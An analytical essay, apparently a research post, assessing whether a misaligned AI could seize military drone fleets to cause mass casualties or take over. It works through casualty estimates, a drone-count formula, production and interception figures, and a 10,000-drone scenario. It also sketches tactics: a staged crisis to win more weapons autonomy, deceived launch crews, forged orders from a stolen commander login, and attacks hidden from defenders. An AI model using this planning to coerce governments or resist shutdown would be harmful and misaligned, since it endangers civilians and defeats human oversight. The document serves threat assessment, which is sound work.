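This is some reassurance that even a provocative drone strike need not lead to nuclear war. However, Ukraine claimed responsibility for Spiderweb straight away, and the two countries were already at war. If unidentified drones struck one nuclear power during a crisis with another, its leaders would have to guess who had sent them, perhaps within minutes. Maas and colleagues conclude that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons has a much higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons do. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. Their conclusion covers present and near-term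 military systems and doesn't assume that any AI wants a war.

It is less clear what a misaligned AI would gain. A nuclear war would destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres that the AI might still need to survive. The AI also could not control the war once it began. The Sarajevo assassin, for example, died in prison before the First World War ended. Provoking a nuclear war makes sense only for an AI that wants destruction for its own sake or could manage without human industry.

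A crisis short of war could be far more useful to an AI. Forethought warns that a military facing an existential threat may rush AI systems into service without adequate checks. An AI could therefore use a small attack to frighten a state into giving software more control over its weapons. It would need no knowing accomplices, because generals and ministers would make these decisions in good faith. If the first attempt failed, the AI could try again, provided nobody discovered who was behind it. But each attempt would leave wreckage, and investigators might find the software in it still readable, as it was in the Zaporizhzhia drone.

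### Which premises survive

The premise that each platform acts briefly and over a limited area survives only in part, because trucks carried Spiderweb's short-range drones across Russia.

Spiderweb also supports the premise that people must launch and resupply the platforms, but a single well-prepared attack was still possible.

Each platform destroys few objects, but the harm that follows is often large. By the independent estimates, Spiderweb destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones, yet Russia lost bombers that it cannot replace. When a small force could attack valuable targets, an assessor should ask what depends on each target and how long it would take to replace.

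A takeover requires lasting control, and weapons are only one way to get it. The premise that it requires force that is either immediately decisive or renewable therefore needs the most correction. That premise holds for an AI that has nothing except its weapons, but soldiers who accept a new ruler, or states that go to war with each other, can supply force that the AI lacks.

A few platforms therefore let an AI cause disruption, but how much leverage they add depends on what else the AI has. Controlling ten armed drones near a capital would be a serious crime, but it probably wouldn't bring an AI to power if the AI had no supporters and engineers could shut it down that afternoon. The same ten drones would be much more dangerous if the AI already advised a general who wanted to be president.

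## How many platforms mass harm would take

An AI with no human ally to put in power would have to rely on force, and it would need a great many small drones because each does little damage. Several researchers have estimated the number needed for mass killing at anywhere from a few thousand to ten billion, mainly because they assume different amounts of harm and different failure rates.

### Estimates that start from price

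*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (Turchin, 2018) uses the simplest model, in which each drone destroys itself in the attack and so kills at most one person. Turchin rounds the world's population up to 10 billion, which gives 10 billion drones. A small camera drone cost about $30 at the time, so the drones would cost $300 billion in total. He considers this too much even for a superpower, which he assumes would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon.

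The model assumes that every drone works, meets no defences and starts within reach of its victim, so it leaves out most of what makes attacks fail. Turchin himself points out that small drones fly for only about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, so carrying them within range of their victims would cost more than the drones.

The model also holds only if the drones coordinate perfectly. If *n* drones each picked one of *N* people at random, they would reach only a share 1 − e^(−*n*/*N*) of them, because many drones would pick the same people. Ten billion drones would reach about 63% of ten billion people, and reaching 99% would take about 46 billion.

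Turchin concludes that drones alone are unlikely to become an existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity. He puts the chance at about 1%, without deriving the figure. He thinks it much more likely that drones would add to the damage of a world war and help to bring about the collapse of civilisation. Even a global catastrophe would require four conditions:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrives late compared with narrow AI and cheap manufacturing.
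2. Factories can make drones for less than $1 each.
3. Defences against drones fall behind.
4. Military powers come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

An FPV drone with explosives still costs about $500, far more than $1. Turchin expected mass production to cut costs, and cited a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021. Maas and colleagues put sales in 2020 at around five million.

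The condition about AGI applies differently when the danger is an AI takeover. Turchin included it to answer people who expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone could build enough drones. But an AI that could plan a takeover would be very advanced, so in this case the two dangers arrive together. Turchin considers this case separately and suggests that a mildly superintelligent AI might seize existing military robots because it had no time to build its own. Its leverage would then depend on how many drones militaries had already built.

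Anthony Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, starts with a smaller attack and a higher price. Aguirre works with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. He supposes that mass production brings the cost of a small armed drone down to $100. Half of the drones fail, so each death takes two drones, or $200, and he doubles that to $400 to allow for delivery. At this rate, 100,000 deaths would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. (Maas and colleagues call these 100,000 "casualties", a word that often includes the wounded, but Aguirre wrote "kills".)

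A commenter on the post replied that drones costing $100 fly only about 100 metres, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any time, and that the rest would take shelter as the alarm spread. The commenter added that an order for hundreds of thousands of armed drones would be too large for any group without state backing. Aguirre answered that the commenter was assuming little progress in weapons and a willingness to defend every possible target. He agreed that small states were a greater danger than terrorist groups.

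The war in Ukraine suggests that Aguirre underestimates how many drones and how much money an attacker would need. In December 2025, Ukrainian drones flew about ten missions for each Russian casualty confirmed on video. At that rate, 100,000 casualties would take a million launches. With one-use drones at $500 each, and the same doubling for delivery, the cost would be $1 billion, or 25 times Aguirre's figure. An attack on a city with few jammers would probably take fewer launches. But Aguirre assumed the 50% success rate and the delivery cost rather than measuring them, and a small change in either would change the estimate considerably.

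### From thousands of casualties to a million deaths

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in unmanned systems, argues that drone swarms qualify if they carry weapons and both move and choose targets without human control. He compares them with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Swarms can kill on a similar scale because their owner can keep adding drones. They are also likely to kill indiscriminately because their software cannot yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They do not harm people in any new way, since a drone's bomb works like any other bomb, but Kallenborn considers the first two similarities enough.

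His threshold is low. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he gives one or two thousand casualties as examples of where somebody might set it. He notes that the chipmaker Intel flew 2,018 drones at once in 2018, and says that the same number of drones with bombs could certainly cause mass casualties. He is claiming only that this is possible, because he doesn't estimate in either work how many of the drones would get through.

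Maas and colleagues use a much higher threshold, a million deaths across several regions, which they think autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach in the near term. Part of their reasoning is that a state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little by spending $40 million on drones to do similar damage, since estimates for a North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. This is a reason for a state not to build the fleet, but it would hardly matter to an AI that took over a fleet someone else had paid for.

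Maas and colleagues also argue from supply. They cite a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers around the world would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones but only 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones, a thousand times the number of attack drones forecast. But they note that commercial factories could make such numbers feasible if they all switched to weapons, and that a state preparing to fight an equal might buy far more drones than forecast. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with attacks by up to a million drones.

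### Whether cities are already within reach

Choussat disagrees about how soon the danger could arrive. He argues that software can be much less capable if it only has to attack anyone it finds in a city than if it has to fight on a battlefield, where a drone must avoid hitting its own side, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who does not care who dies avoids most of these problems. Choussat therefore thinks that ethics and more pressing military needs hold such weapons back more than engineering does, and that building them would mostly mean combining existing technology.

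The first part of this argument is convincing, since it is easier to recognise a person than an enemy. The claim that the technology is nearly ready has less support. The drone that attacked the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 had a large, stationary target and still hit a wall before reaching it. Choussat also writes about what an attacker could build, and a fleet of thousands is much harder to build than a working prototype.

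Some readers object to Choussat's argument on the grounds that anyone who wants to kill indiscriminately already has cheaper and simpler means. Others say terrorist groups lack the engineers to develop such a fleet and could not keep so large a programme secret, or that weak states would want one mainly to deter an invasion. Choussat replies that only a nuclear weapon can threaten as many people with so small a load. He also expects that once major armies mass-produce autonomous drones, some will reach armed groups through smuggling or state sponsors.

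The objection about secrecy is a good one in the case of terrorists, but a misaligned AI might not need a secret programme, because a state could build the fleet openly for its own defence and the AI would only have to gain control of it.

| Estimate | Harm considered | Drones implied | Assumptions about failure, defence and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | Death of everyone, rounded to 10 billion people | 10 billion | No failures, no defences, free delivery |
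| Aguirre | 100,000 deaths | 200,000 | Half fail, and delivery doubles the cost |
| Kallenborn | Thousands of casualties | A few thousand | No success rate given, but defences could matter greatly |
| Maas and colleagues | One million deaths in several regions | Two million at Aguirre's success rate | Delivery left aside |
| Choussat | Mass killing in one city | No total for a given number of deaths | Defences protect only parts of a city |

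### The general formula

An assessor can put all these estimates on the same footing with one formula:

platforms needed = harm / (share ready × hit rate × harm per hit)

Harm is the total the attacker wants to cause, such as a number of deaths. The share ready is the proportion of the fleet that is armed, working, close enough to reach a target, and actually launched. Harm per hit is the average harm each strike causes. The formula applies to one-use weapons. For a platform that carries several munitions, the denominator must also include the number it can use before reloading.

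Published figures from Ukraine give rough wartime values for the share of drones that are ready and their hit rate. Choussat says that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, so the two values multiplied together give about 25% for those types. That would be the result if both were 50%. A 50% hit rate is not far from the 43% of flights in which a drone from Jakub Jajcay's team hit its intended target and exploded.

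TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* reports Ukraine's claim that its drones struck more than 800,000 targets in the first part of 2026 and killed or seriously wounded about 167,000 Russian soldiers. That is about 0.2 casualties per hit, well below the one death per drone in Turchin's model. These values also imply ten launches per casualty, which matches the December 2025 figure.

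At those rates, a million casualties would take 1,000,000 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 20 million drones. A million deaths would take more, because many casualties survive. The table shows how the number of drones changes with different inputs.

| Case | Share ready | Hit rate | Casualties per hit | Drones for one million casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's assumptions | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 million |
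| Aguirre's assumptions | 100% | 50% | 1 | 2 million |
| Wartime rates | 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 20 million |
| Better guidance | 50% | 90% | 0.2 | 11 million |
| Strong defences | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 100 million |
| Few drones within range | 5% | 50% | 0.2 | 200 million |
| One casualty per hit | 50% | 50% | 1 | 4 million |

For 100,000 casualties, every number in the last column is a tenth as large. The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any one of them doubles the fleet needed.

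Turchin and Aguirre both set the share of platforms ready for an attack at 100%, which makes that share easy to overlook. But most of Ukraine's small drones are near the front, and few could reach a large city from there. Counting a whole national stock as available for an attack elsewhere could overstate the number available by a factor of ten or more.

Neither the share ready nor the hit rate can exceed 100%, and raising both to that limit would cut the wartime figure only from 20 million to 5 million. Harm per hit has no such ceiling and is the least certain input. The Ukrainian average includes strikes on vehicles, guns and depots, many of which hurt nobody. An attack on crowds could raise harm per hit well above 0.2. But the average would probably fall quickly as people took shelter, so applying the rate from the first minutes to the whole attack would overstate the harm.

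The inputs also affect one another. A larger salvo can raise the hit rate, but several drones may also go after the same target, which lowers the harm per drone. The formula therefore gives an order of magnitude, so an assessor should report a range.

### What factories now produce

Governments at war publish production plans and capacities more readily than counts of finished drones. For Ukraine, TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* gives independent analysts' estimates of actual output. LIGA.net's *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) gives the capacity that Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council claims across more than 160 companies. 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) describes the defence ministry's plan for the year.

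The Russian figures come from Ukrainian intelligence or officials. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* gives an estimate of Russian output, and Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* gives Russia's plan as described by Ukraine's commander-in-chief. Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) reports a separate Russian order that Ukrainian intelligence calls a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences. For the United States, UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports one order the Pentagon placed with a Ukrainian company.

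| Country | Number of drones | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million in 2025 | Estimated output, including naval drones | TechRadar |
| Ukraine | 5–6 million in 2026 | Projected output | TechRadar |
| Ukraine | More than 7 million in 2026 | A plan without secure funding | 24 Канал |
| Ukraine | More than 8 million a year | Capacity for FPV drones | LIGA.net |
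| Ukraine | 10 million a year | President Zelensky's claim | TechRadar |
| Russia | 1.2–1.8 million a year | Ukrainian intelligence's estimate of output | TechRadar |
| Russia | 7.3 million in 2026 | Planned FPV drones | Censor.NET |
| Russia | More than 100,000 in 2026 | One order, for a campaign against air defences | Katola |
| China | About 2 million a year | Mostly civilian drones for beginners | TechRadar |
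| United States | 1,320 | One additional order for FPV drones | UA.News |

The analysts' estimates are the safest guide to what Ukraine has built. Factories produce at capacity only if someone pays for the drones, and a major in Ukraine's army told 24 Канал that funding for the ministry's plan was still uncertain. Zelensky's figure of 10 million is nearly double the analysts' projection for 2026. He may have meant capacity, since TechRadar describes the same figure that way.

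Purchase figures can also mislead. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That figure covers only what one buyer received. If the analysts are right, total production will have grown by a quarter to a half.

Russia's plan for FPV drones is at least four times its estimated yearly output. Either the estimate is out of date or Russia intended a very steep increase. Ukrainian officials also have reasons to stress the threat. Russia does seem to be spending more on larger weapons. Fratsyvir (2026), in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, relays Zelensky's account of Russian documents setting out the 2027 budget.

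The Chinese and American figures are too limited to compare military strength, because the Chinese estimate combines military drones with the civilian majority and the Pentagon order is a single contract. China's civilian output still matters, because factories that make two million simple drones a year could presumably make weapons as well.

### Which premises production has overtaken

Production has plainly overtaken Maas and colleagues' supply argument. At the rate projected for 2026, Ukraine builds 2,000 drones about every three hours. Janes expected the whole world to buy that many attack drones in a decade. Janes was probably counting large military aircraft, not $500 quadcopters, so the two numbers are not quite comparable. But cheap drones now do much of the killing once expected of expensive ones, so a forecast that excluded them was a poor guide to the danger.

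On Aguirre's assumptions, Ukraine's output for 2026 would be more than twice the number of drones needed to kill a million people. At wartime rates, a million casualties would require 20 million drones, and Ukraine's output would be between a quarter and a third of that. Maas and colleagues' conclusion may therefore still hold, but it now depends on how many drones fail and how little harm each hit does, and no longer on a shortage of drones.

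The case for low leverage also assumes that nobody can launch enough platforms at once for their small effects to add up to a decisive one. Mass production has weakened this assumption by supplying the drones, but crews still have to launch them. According to Censor.NET, Ukrainian drones flew nearly 357,000 missions in April 2026, or about 12,000 a day. At that pace, the 200,000 launches in Aguirre's example would take 17 days, and two million would take five and a half months. In the wartime case, crews launch 10 million of the 20 million drones, which would take more than two years.

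Those times are long enough for people to notice that something is wrong, refuse to continue and disable the drones. But a force could launch faster in an emergency, and drones stored ready to fly could launch much faster still. An assessor should therefore watch the number of drones already armed and in launchers more closely than yearly production.

Yearly production is also a poor measure of how many stored drones an AI would find. Ukraine's projected output is 420,000 to 500,000 drones a month, not far above the number of missions it flies. Some missions reuse drones, so a stock can build up, but fighting at the front uses up much of each month's output. A country at peace that bought a million drones and kept them might offer an AI a larger fleet than Ukraine would, despite having fewer factories.

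### Why a casualty threshold is not a takeover threshold

None of these numbers marks the point at which an AI would gain control. An attack that killed a million people would be among the worst in history, but more than 99.9% of the world's people would survive it. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and was still on the winning side. By Ukraine's count, drones alone killed or seriously wounded 167,000 Russian soldiers in part of 2026, and Russia kept fighting. Turchin thinks humanity could survive losing nine-tenths of its population.

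Casualty thresholds also count every death equally, but a takeover depends heavily on who can still act. An attack that killed a million people but none of the engineers who could shut the AI down might only give those engineers a reason to shut it down sooner. Coups have succeeded with hardly any deaths because the rest of the army accepted the new ruler.

Kallenborn's analysis of deterrence is about states, but it helps to separate harm from control. He thinks swarms could kill large numbers of people but would deter other states poorly compared with nuclear weapons. A threat deters only if the opponent believes it will work, and there are many ways to stop drones. Choussat is more confident that swarms would deter, but he compares them with chemical and biological weapons, which are harder to control. Both could be right, since a swarm may deter a government more reliably than a chemical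 weapon but much less reliably than a nuclear missile.

An AI trying to take over would need more than deterrence, which leaves the opponent in power and only requires it to hold back. The AI would have to make governments give up power for good, which they resist much harder. Choussat describes drones in waiting mode that keep a city's people indoors for weeks. That could starve the city, but it would not make officials elsewhere obey, and the AI would have to do the same in many other places before nobody was left to oppose it.

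An assessor can still use the formula by replacing deaths with whatever the AI must achieve. Suppose a takeover depended on keeping people out of 1,000 places for a week, and each place took five hits. At the wartime rates, with half the drones ready and half of those hitting their targets, this would take 1,000 × 5 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 20,000 drones. That is a thousandth of the number needed to cause a million casualties, and Ukraine builds as many in less than two days. If people came back every week and the AI had to repeat the attack for a year, it would need more than a million drones and crews willing to carry out 52 attacks.

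## Whether a fleet could act as one force under an AI's command

A country can own 20,000 drones without being able to use them together. Many may be in crates without warheads, or run software that works only with their maker's controller. Russian forces used 8,836 one-use drones against Ukraine in 24 hours, and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola, 2026, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*). Yet the largest long-range raid on Ukraine, over 13 and 14 May, involved only 1,567 drones (Kyiv Independent, *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*). Most of the 10,000 were therefore probably short-range drones that separate crews aimed at targets in their own part of the front, so an AI that took over one crew's equipment would have gained only a few of them.

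An AI could gain the combined force of a fleet's drones only if enough of them were armed and ready, one command system could reach them, and enough got through defences. If the AI had to attack more than once, somebody would also have to replace the losses.

### Enough platforms armed and ready

Governments announce how many drones they buy far more often than how many they could launch tomorrow. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the United States delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026 to Central Command, which runs its operations in the Middle East. Russia sent about that many drones, including decoys, against Ukraine in one day in May. The American stock should grow quickly. According to Swarm Defense (2026), one of the companies competing for the work, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program plans to deliver 340,000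 drones by January 2028.

A delivered drone isn't ready until it has a charged battery or full tank, a warhead, current software and a crew. Stored drones also go out of date. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, as saying in September 2026 that newer technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the military has finished buying it.

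A force can save up drones to have more ready for one big day. President Zelensky said Russia had done this before the May raid, according to Libertatea's *Rusia s-a năpustit asupra Ucrainei cu un număr record de drone* (2026). The weekly total in *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) supports his claim. Russia launched about 2,500 drones between 11 and 17 May, so nearly two-thirds of them flew within two days. A force's record for drones launched in one day is therefore a better guide to what an AI could use than the force's total stock or daily average.

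### One command system that reaches them

To use many drones at once, an AI needs a way to give each one a mission and get it launched, but it doesn't necessarily need a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) distinguishes a swarm, in which drones exchange information and redistribute targets after losses, from a large salvo, such as a hundred drones flying preprogrammed routes. Drones can also follow synchronised plans without communicating. Russia's raids are mostly salvos, and they do great damage. An AI could plan a salvo in advance too, and would need the drones to coordinate in flight only if it expected conditions to change on the way.

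The swarms militaries have shown are small. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, Israel became the first state to use one in combat in May 2021. In Ukraine, the company Swarmer makes Styx, software that lets drones divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves and adjust to losses. Militarnyi describes combat use with three, eight or even 25 drones.

TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* relays a claim in the Russian defence ministry's journal that groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones shared out roles in this way in February 2026. Militarnyi knows of no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds coordinate like this. Both could be right, since 30 drones are far fewer than hundreds, but the Russian claim comes from the military that flew the drones.

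China claims to have the largest drone swarm, a system called Atlas. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) describes a demonstration on state television in March 2026. One operator can supposedly control up to 96 drones from one command vehicle. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so it could launch them all in under two and a half minutes. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* warns that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state. Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026) reports that CETC, the state company whose logo appears on the launcher, cautioned in September that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

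American companies make large claims too. Swarm Defense says its software lets one operator fly thousands of drones without collisions, but it developed that software for entertainment shows, where nobody jams the drones or shoots at them. Swarm Aero (2026) reports a smaller but more relevant result from a US Navy exercise, in which one operator used its Legion program to run seven different platforms in the air and at sea, and all three live shots hit.

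| System | Platforms under one operator or in one group | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styx (Ukraine) | Up to about 25 | Combat | Militarnyi |
| Geran-2 groups (Russia) | 20–30 | Combat, February 2026 | Defence ministry journal, in TASS |
| Atlas (China) | Up to 96 | Claimed capacity, with a test in March 2026 | State media, in Report |
| Legion (United States) | Seven, of different kinds | Navy exercise, 2026 | Swarm Aero, maker |

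Ukraine has gone furthest in connecting different kinds of drone. In May 2026 Dan Driscoll, then the US Army secretary, told senators that Ukraine's Delta system links every drone, sensor and weapon in one network, which the US military had not yet done (Military Times, *Ukraine’s battlefield integration surpasses US military’s, Army secretary says*, 2026). But a network that shares information does not necessarily fly the drones. Two Chinese air force researchers say that Delta lets a Ukrainian unit strike a target in its assigned area without asking for further permission, if its superiors have already delegated the authority (DroneXL, *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First*, 2026). An AI that controlled such a network could mislead many units at once with false targets, but would still need their pilots to carry out the attacks.

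Ukraine's swarms, which would need fewer pilots, are at an earlier stage. Deputy commander-in-chief Andrii Lebedenko said in May that swarm projects were not yet large-scale, but that a massive deployment was possible in the coming years, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, said that his company's technology had been used in combat since April 2024 and that people still choose the targets.

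The United States has connected less of its equipment, but wants more direct control. Driscoll blamed the lack of connection on a budget process that had encouraged companies to protect their intellectual property and build "walled gardens". In Operation Jailbreak, Army engineers and 30 to 50 companies set out to make thousands of pieces of equipment share data. Another programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is meant to let one operator control vehicles from different makers. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the Pentagon opened a competition for it, worth up to $100 million, in January 2026 and had not published results late in the year.

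The Pentagon wants commanders to direct autonomous weapons in plain language, by voice or text. An AI that had obtained a commander's login could write such an order as easily as a person could. Swarm Aero claims that it can connect a new make of drone in hours or days. If so, incompatible software would stop an AI from commanding different makes together only until somebody decided to connect them.

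The way militaries are organised also separates their drones. According to Shephard Media's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems*, the US Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command each sought common controllers in the same year. These separate efforts could easily produce four incompatible controllers. The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, and Ryan sees this as a chance to manage drones, their communications links and their software together. Europe has yet to choose between closed software, which works with only one company's drones, and open software, which runs many makes. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* predicts that the choice will have lasting effects. Open software lets a military buy from more suppliers, but it could also let an AI reach more drones through one program.

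China's military is debating how much approval its officers should need before they act. An October commentary in its newspaper, the PLA Daily, said that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they needed approval "level by level" before striking. It called for frontline units to gain authority automatically under sudden threat, while large operations stayed under central command. An AI that compromised a central headquarters could send orders to a whole fleet, but many people might question those orders before they were carried out. If units decided for themselves, a forged order would reach fewer drones but also face fewer checks.

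By late 2026, none of these programmes had shown one controller running thousands of armed drones of different makes. An AI that also deceived the launch crews might still reach more drones than any controller can operate.

### Enough drones get through defences

Defences become saturated when more drones attack at once than the defenders can engage. Suppose a city's defenders can engage 1,000 drones in a night and stop 95% of those. If 1,000 drones attack, 50 get through. If 1,500 attack, 550 get through, because the defenders never engage 500 of them. A raid 50% larger therefore gets eleven times as many drones through. In general, if *n* drones attack and the defenders can engage only *C* of them, stopping a share *p* of those, then *n* − *pC* get through.

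Ukraine's counts of Russian raids show how close its defences have come to this point. The 2025 figures come from Dnevnik.hr's *Rusija lansirala gotovo 1000 Geran dronova na Ukrajinu* (2026) and *Рой в 1000 дронов* (2026) from 360.ru, a Russian outlet that cites Ukrainian data. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russians launch record 1,428 drones against Ukraine in one day* covers the two record days of early 2026. Fakti.bg's *Russia claims to have shot down 1,198 Ukrainian drones* and *Ukraine neutralized 141 of 162 Russian drones overnight* give figures for three smaller raids in November.

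| Raid | Drones launched | Shot down or jammed | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | 728 | Not stated | Not stated | 360.ru |
| September 2025 | 810 | Not stated | Not stated | Dnevnik.hr, with the month from 360.ru |
| 24 March 2026 | 948 | 906 | 95.6% | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 13–14 May 2026, over 24 hours | 1,428 | 1,362 | 95.4% | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 13 November 2026 | 117 | 80 | 68% | Fakti.bg |
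| 22 November 2026 | 186 | 161 | 87% | Fakti.bg |
| Late November 2026 | 162 | 141 | 87% | Fakti.bg |

The March and May raids show no clear sign that the drones saturated Ukraine's defences. Russia launched 51% more drones in May, and the number that Ukraine failed to stop rose by 57%, from 42 to 66. That number would have risen far more steeply if the defences had reached their limit. The counts include decoys, so they may overstate how well Ukraine stopped the armed drones.

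Russia also spread the May raid over a whole day and much of the country. The Insider's *Russian forces launch record 1,400 drones at Ukraine over 24 hours* reports that 753 drones came between 8 a.m. and 6:30 p.m., or about 72 an hour, and at least 675 more overnight. The raid is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if 1,400 drones reached one city within an hour. Small groups may already be saturating defences in one place. The Russian journal claims that groups of 20 to 30 Russian drones overloaded Ukraine's defences by 300–400%, but TASS does not explain how this was measured.

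Ukraine's worst interception rates came in November, against much smaller raids, so the type of drone probably mattered more than the number. In the late November raid, 74 of the 162 drones had jet engines. Harasym and colleagues report that Russia's launches of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen in June. Ukraine had built a large force of interceptor drones by May, but then needed new ones that could catch jets.

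A larger raid can also get more drones through without saturating the defences. Thomas Withington of RUSI gives a rule of thumb that 10% of drones reach their targets, according to Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026). If that held for the Ukrainian raid of 16 November, in which Russia claimed 1,336 interceptions, Ukraine launched nearly 1,500 drones and about 150 got through. Under this rule, doubling the number launched would only double the number that got through.

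Repeated raids can also wear defenders down even when no single raid is large enough to saturate the defences. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said in May that the pause between attacks had been too short for crews to rest and equipment to regroup, and that the defenders were using up more ammunition. This gives an attacker that can replace its drones a second advantage, because its later raids meet weaker defences.

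A country at peace would probably have much weaker defences than Ukraine. An AI with access to a network linking sensors as well as drones might also hide an attack from the defenders, so wider access could let more drones get through.

### Somebody replaces the losses

Ukraine's campaign against Russia shows how much a force can do when it keeps replacing its drones. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,198 drones on 13 November, 1,336 on 16 November, 1,441 on 17 November and 1,246 on 28 November, according to Fakti.bg reports including *Russia reports massive Ukrainian attack involving 1,246 drones*. That is more than 5,200 drones in 16 days, though nobody has independently verified the claims. Zelensky said in mid-November that repeated strikes had taken more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity offline, as Fakti.bg's *Moscow* reports, citing Reuters. Reuters could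 not verify his claim, and Russia was still fighting despite the strikes.

The largest raids also have gaps between them. On the night of the 1,246 interceptions, 462 drones flew towards the Moscow region, according to Moscow's mayor. The next night Russia reported shooting down only 17 on the way to Moscow.

Replacing drones requires factories, parts and transport, and people control all of them. Russia builds many of its long-range drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan, where Harasym and colleagues report that the area of the assembly buildings grew by 340 hectares over the year. Parts come from China, and a Chinese state company supplied 46 tonnes of raw material for the carbon fibre in the drones' structures. The computer boards that run some drones' guidance software should be easier to replace, since Kryzhanivska describes them as widely available. People then have to move the finished drones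 hundreds of kilometres to launch sites such as Orel and Kursk.

If an AI launched such drones without permission, the factory workers, the Chinese suppliers and the people who transport the drones could stop helping. Some might not realise anything was wrong, especially in wartime, and stocks near the launch sites would last for a while. But the AI would have to keep these people cooperating for weeks.

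Short-range drones are much easier to replace than long-range ones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia could make more than 19,000 FPV drones a day, according to Dagens' *February status* (2026). Militarnyi reports that Russia makes thousands of long-range Shahed-type drones a month. Launching 3,000 of these every day would take about 90,000 a month. An AI could therefore sustain a daily attack of that size much more easily with short-range drones, but only against places near its stocks and launch crews.

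### A fleet of 10,000 drones

Suppose an AI tries to use a fleet of 10,000 one-use drones, of which 60% are ready. It can reach half of those 6,000 through command software or deceived crews, so 3,000 launch. Defences stop 80% of them, and 600 arrive. The next day, without reloading, those 3,000 drones add nothing. The calculation is:

arrivals = fleet × share ready × share reachable × share that gets through

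Whether 600 arrivals are enough depends on what the AI is trying to do. Suppose that holding off a shutdown takes 300 arrivals in one day, five at each of 60 places, and that coercing a country takes 4,000 arrivals a week for a year. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others constant.

| Change | Launched on day one | Arrive on day one | Arrive each later day | Enough to hold off a shutdown? | Enough for a year of coercion? |
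|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 600 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 40% are ready | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | Yes | No |
| All are ready | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Yes | No |
| The AI reaches 5% of ready drones | 300 | 60 | 0 | No | No |
| The AI reaches all ready drones | 6,000 | 1,200 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Defences stop 95%, as in May 2026 | 3,000 | 150 | 0 | No | No |
| Defences stop 68%, as on 13 November | 3,000 | 960 | 0 | Yes | No |
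| Defences can engage only 1,000 drones, and stop 80% of those | 3,000 | 2,200 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Crews launch 300 replacements a day | 3,000 | 600 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Crews launch 3,000 replacements a day | 3,000 | 600 | 600 | Yes | Yes |

The outcome of the one-day attack depends most on the share of the fleet that an AI could reach and on the strength of the defences. That share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to nearly all, and defences that performed as well as Ukraine's did in May would defeat the attack. Readiness matters less, because it would have to fall below 30% to change the conclusion, which could happen in a neglected stockpile but is unlikely in an army at war.

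The fleet could sustain the year of coercion only if its drones were replaced. Even if all 10,000 drones launched and met no defences, they would provide 4,000 arrivals a week for only two and a half weeks. Holding some back for later would not increase the total. To continue for a year, people would have to build, deliver and launch about 1.1 million drones.

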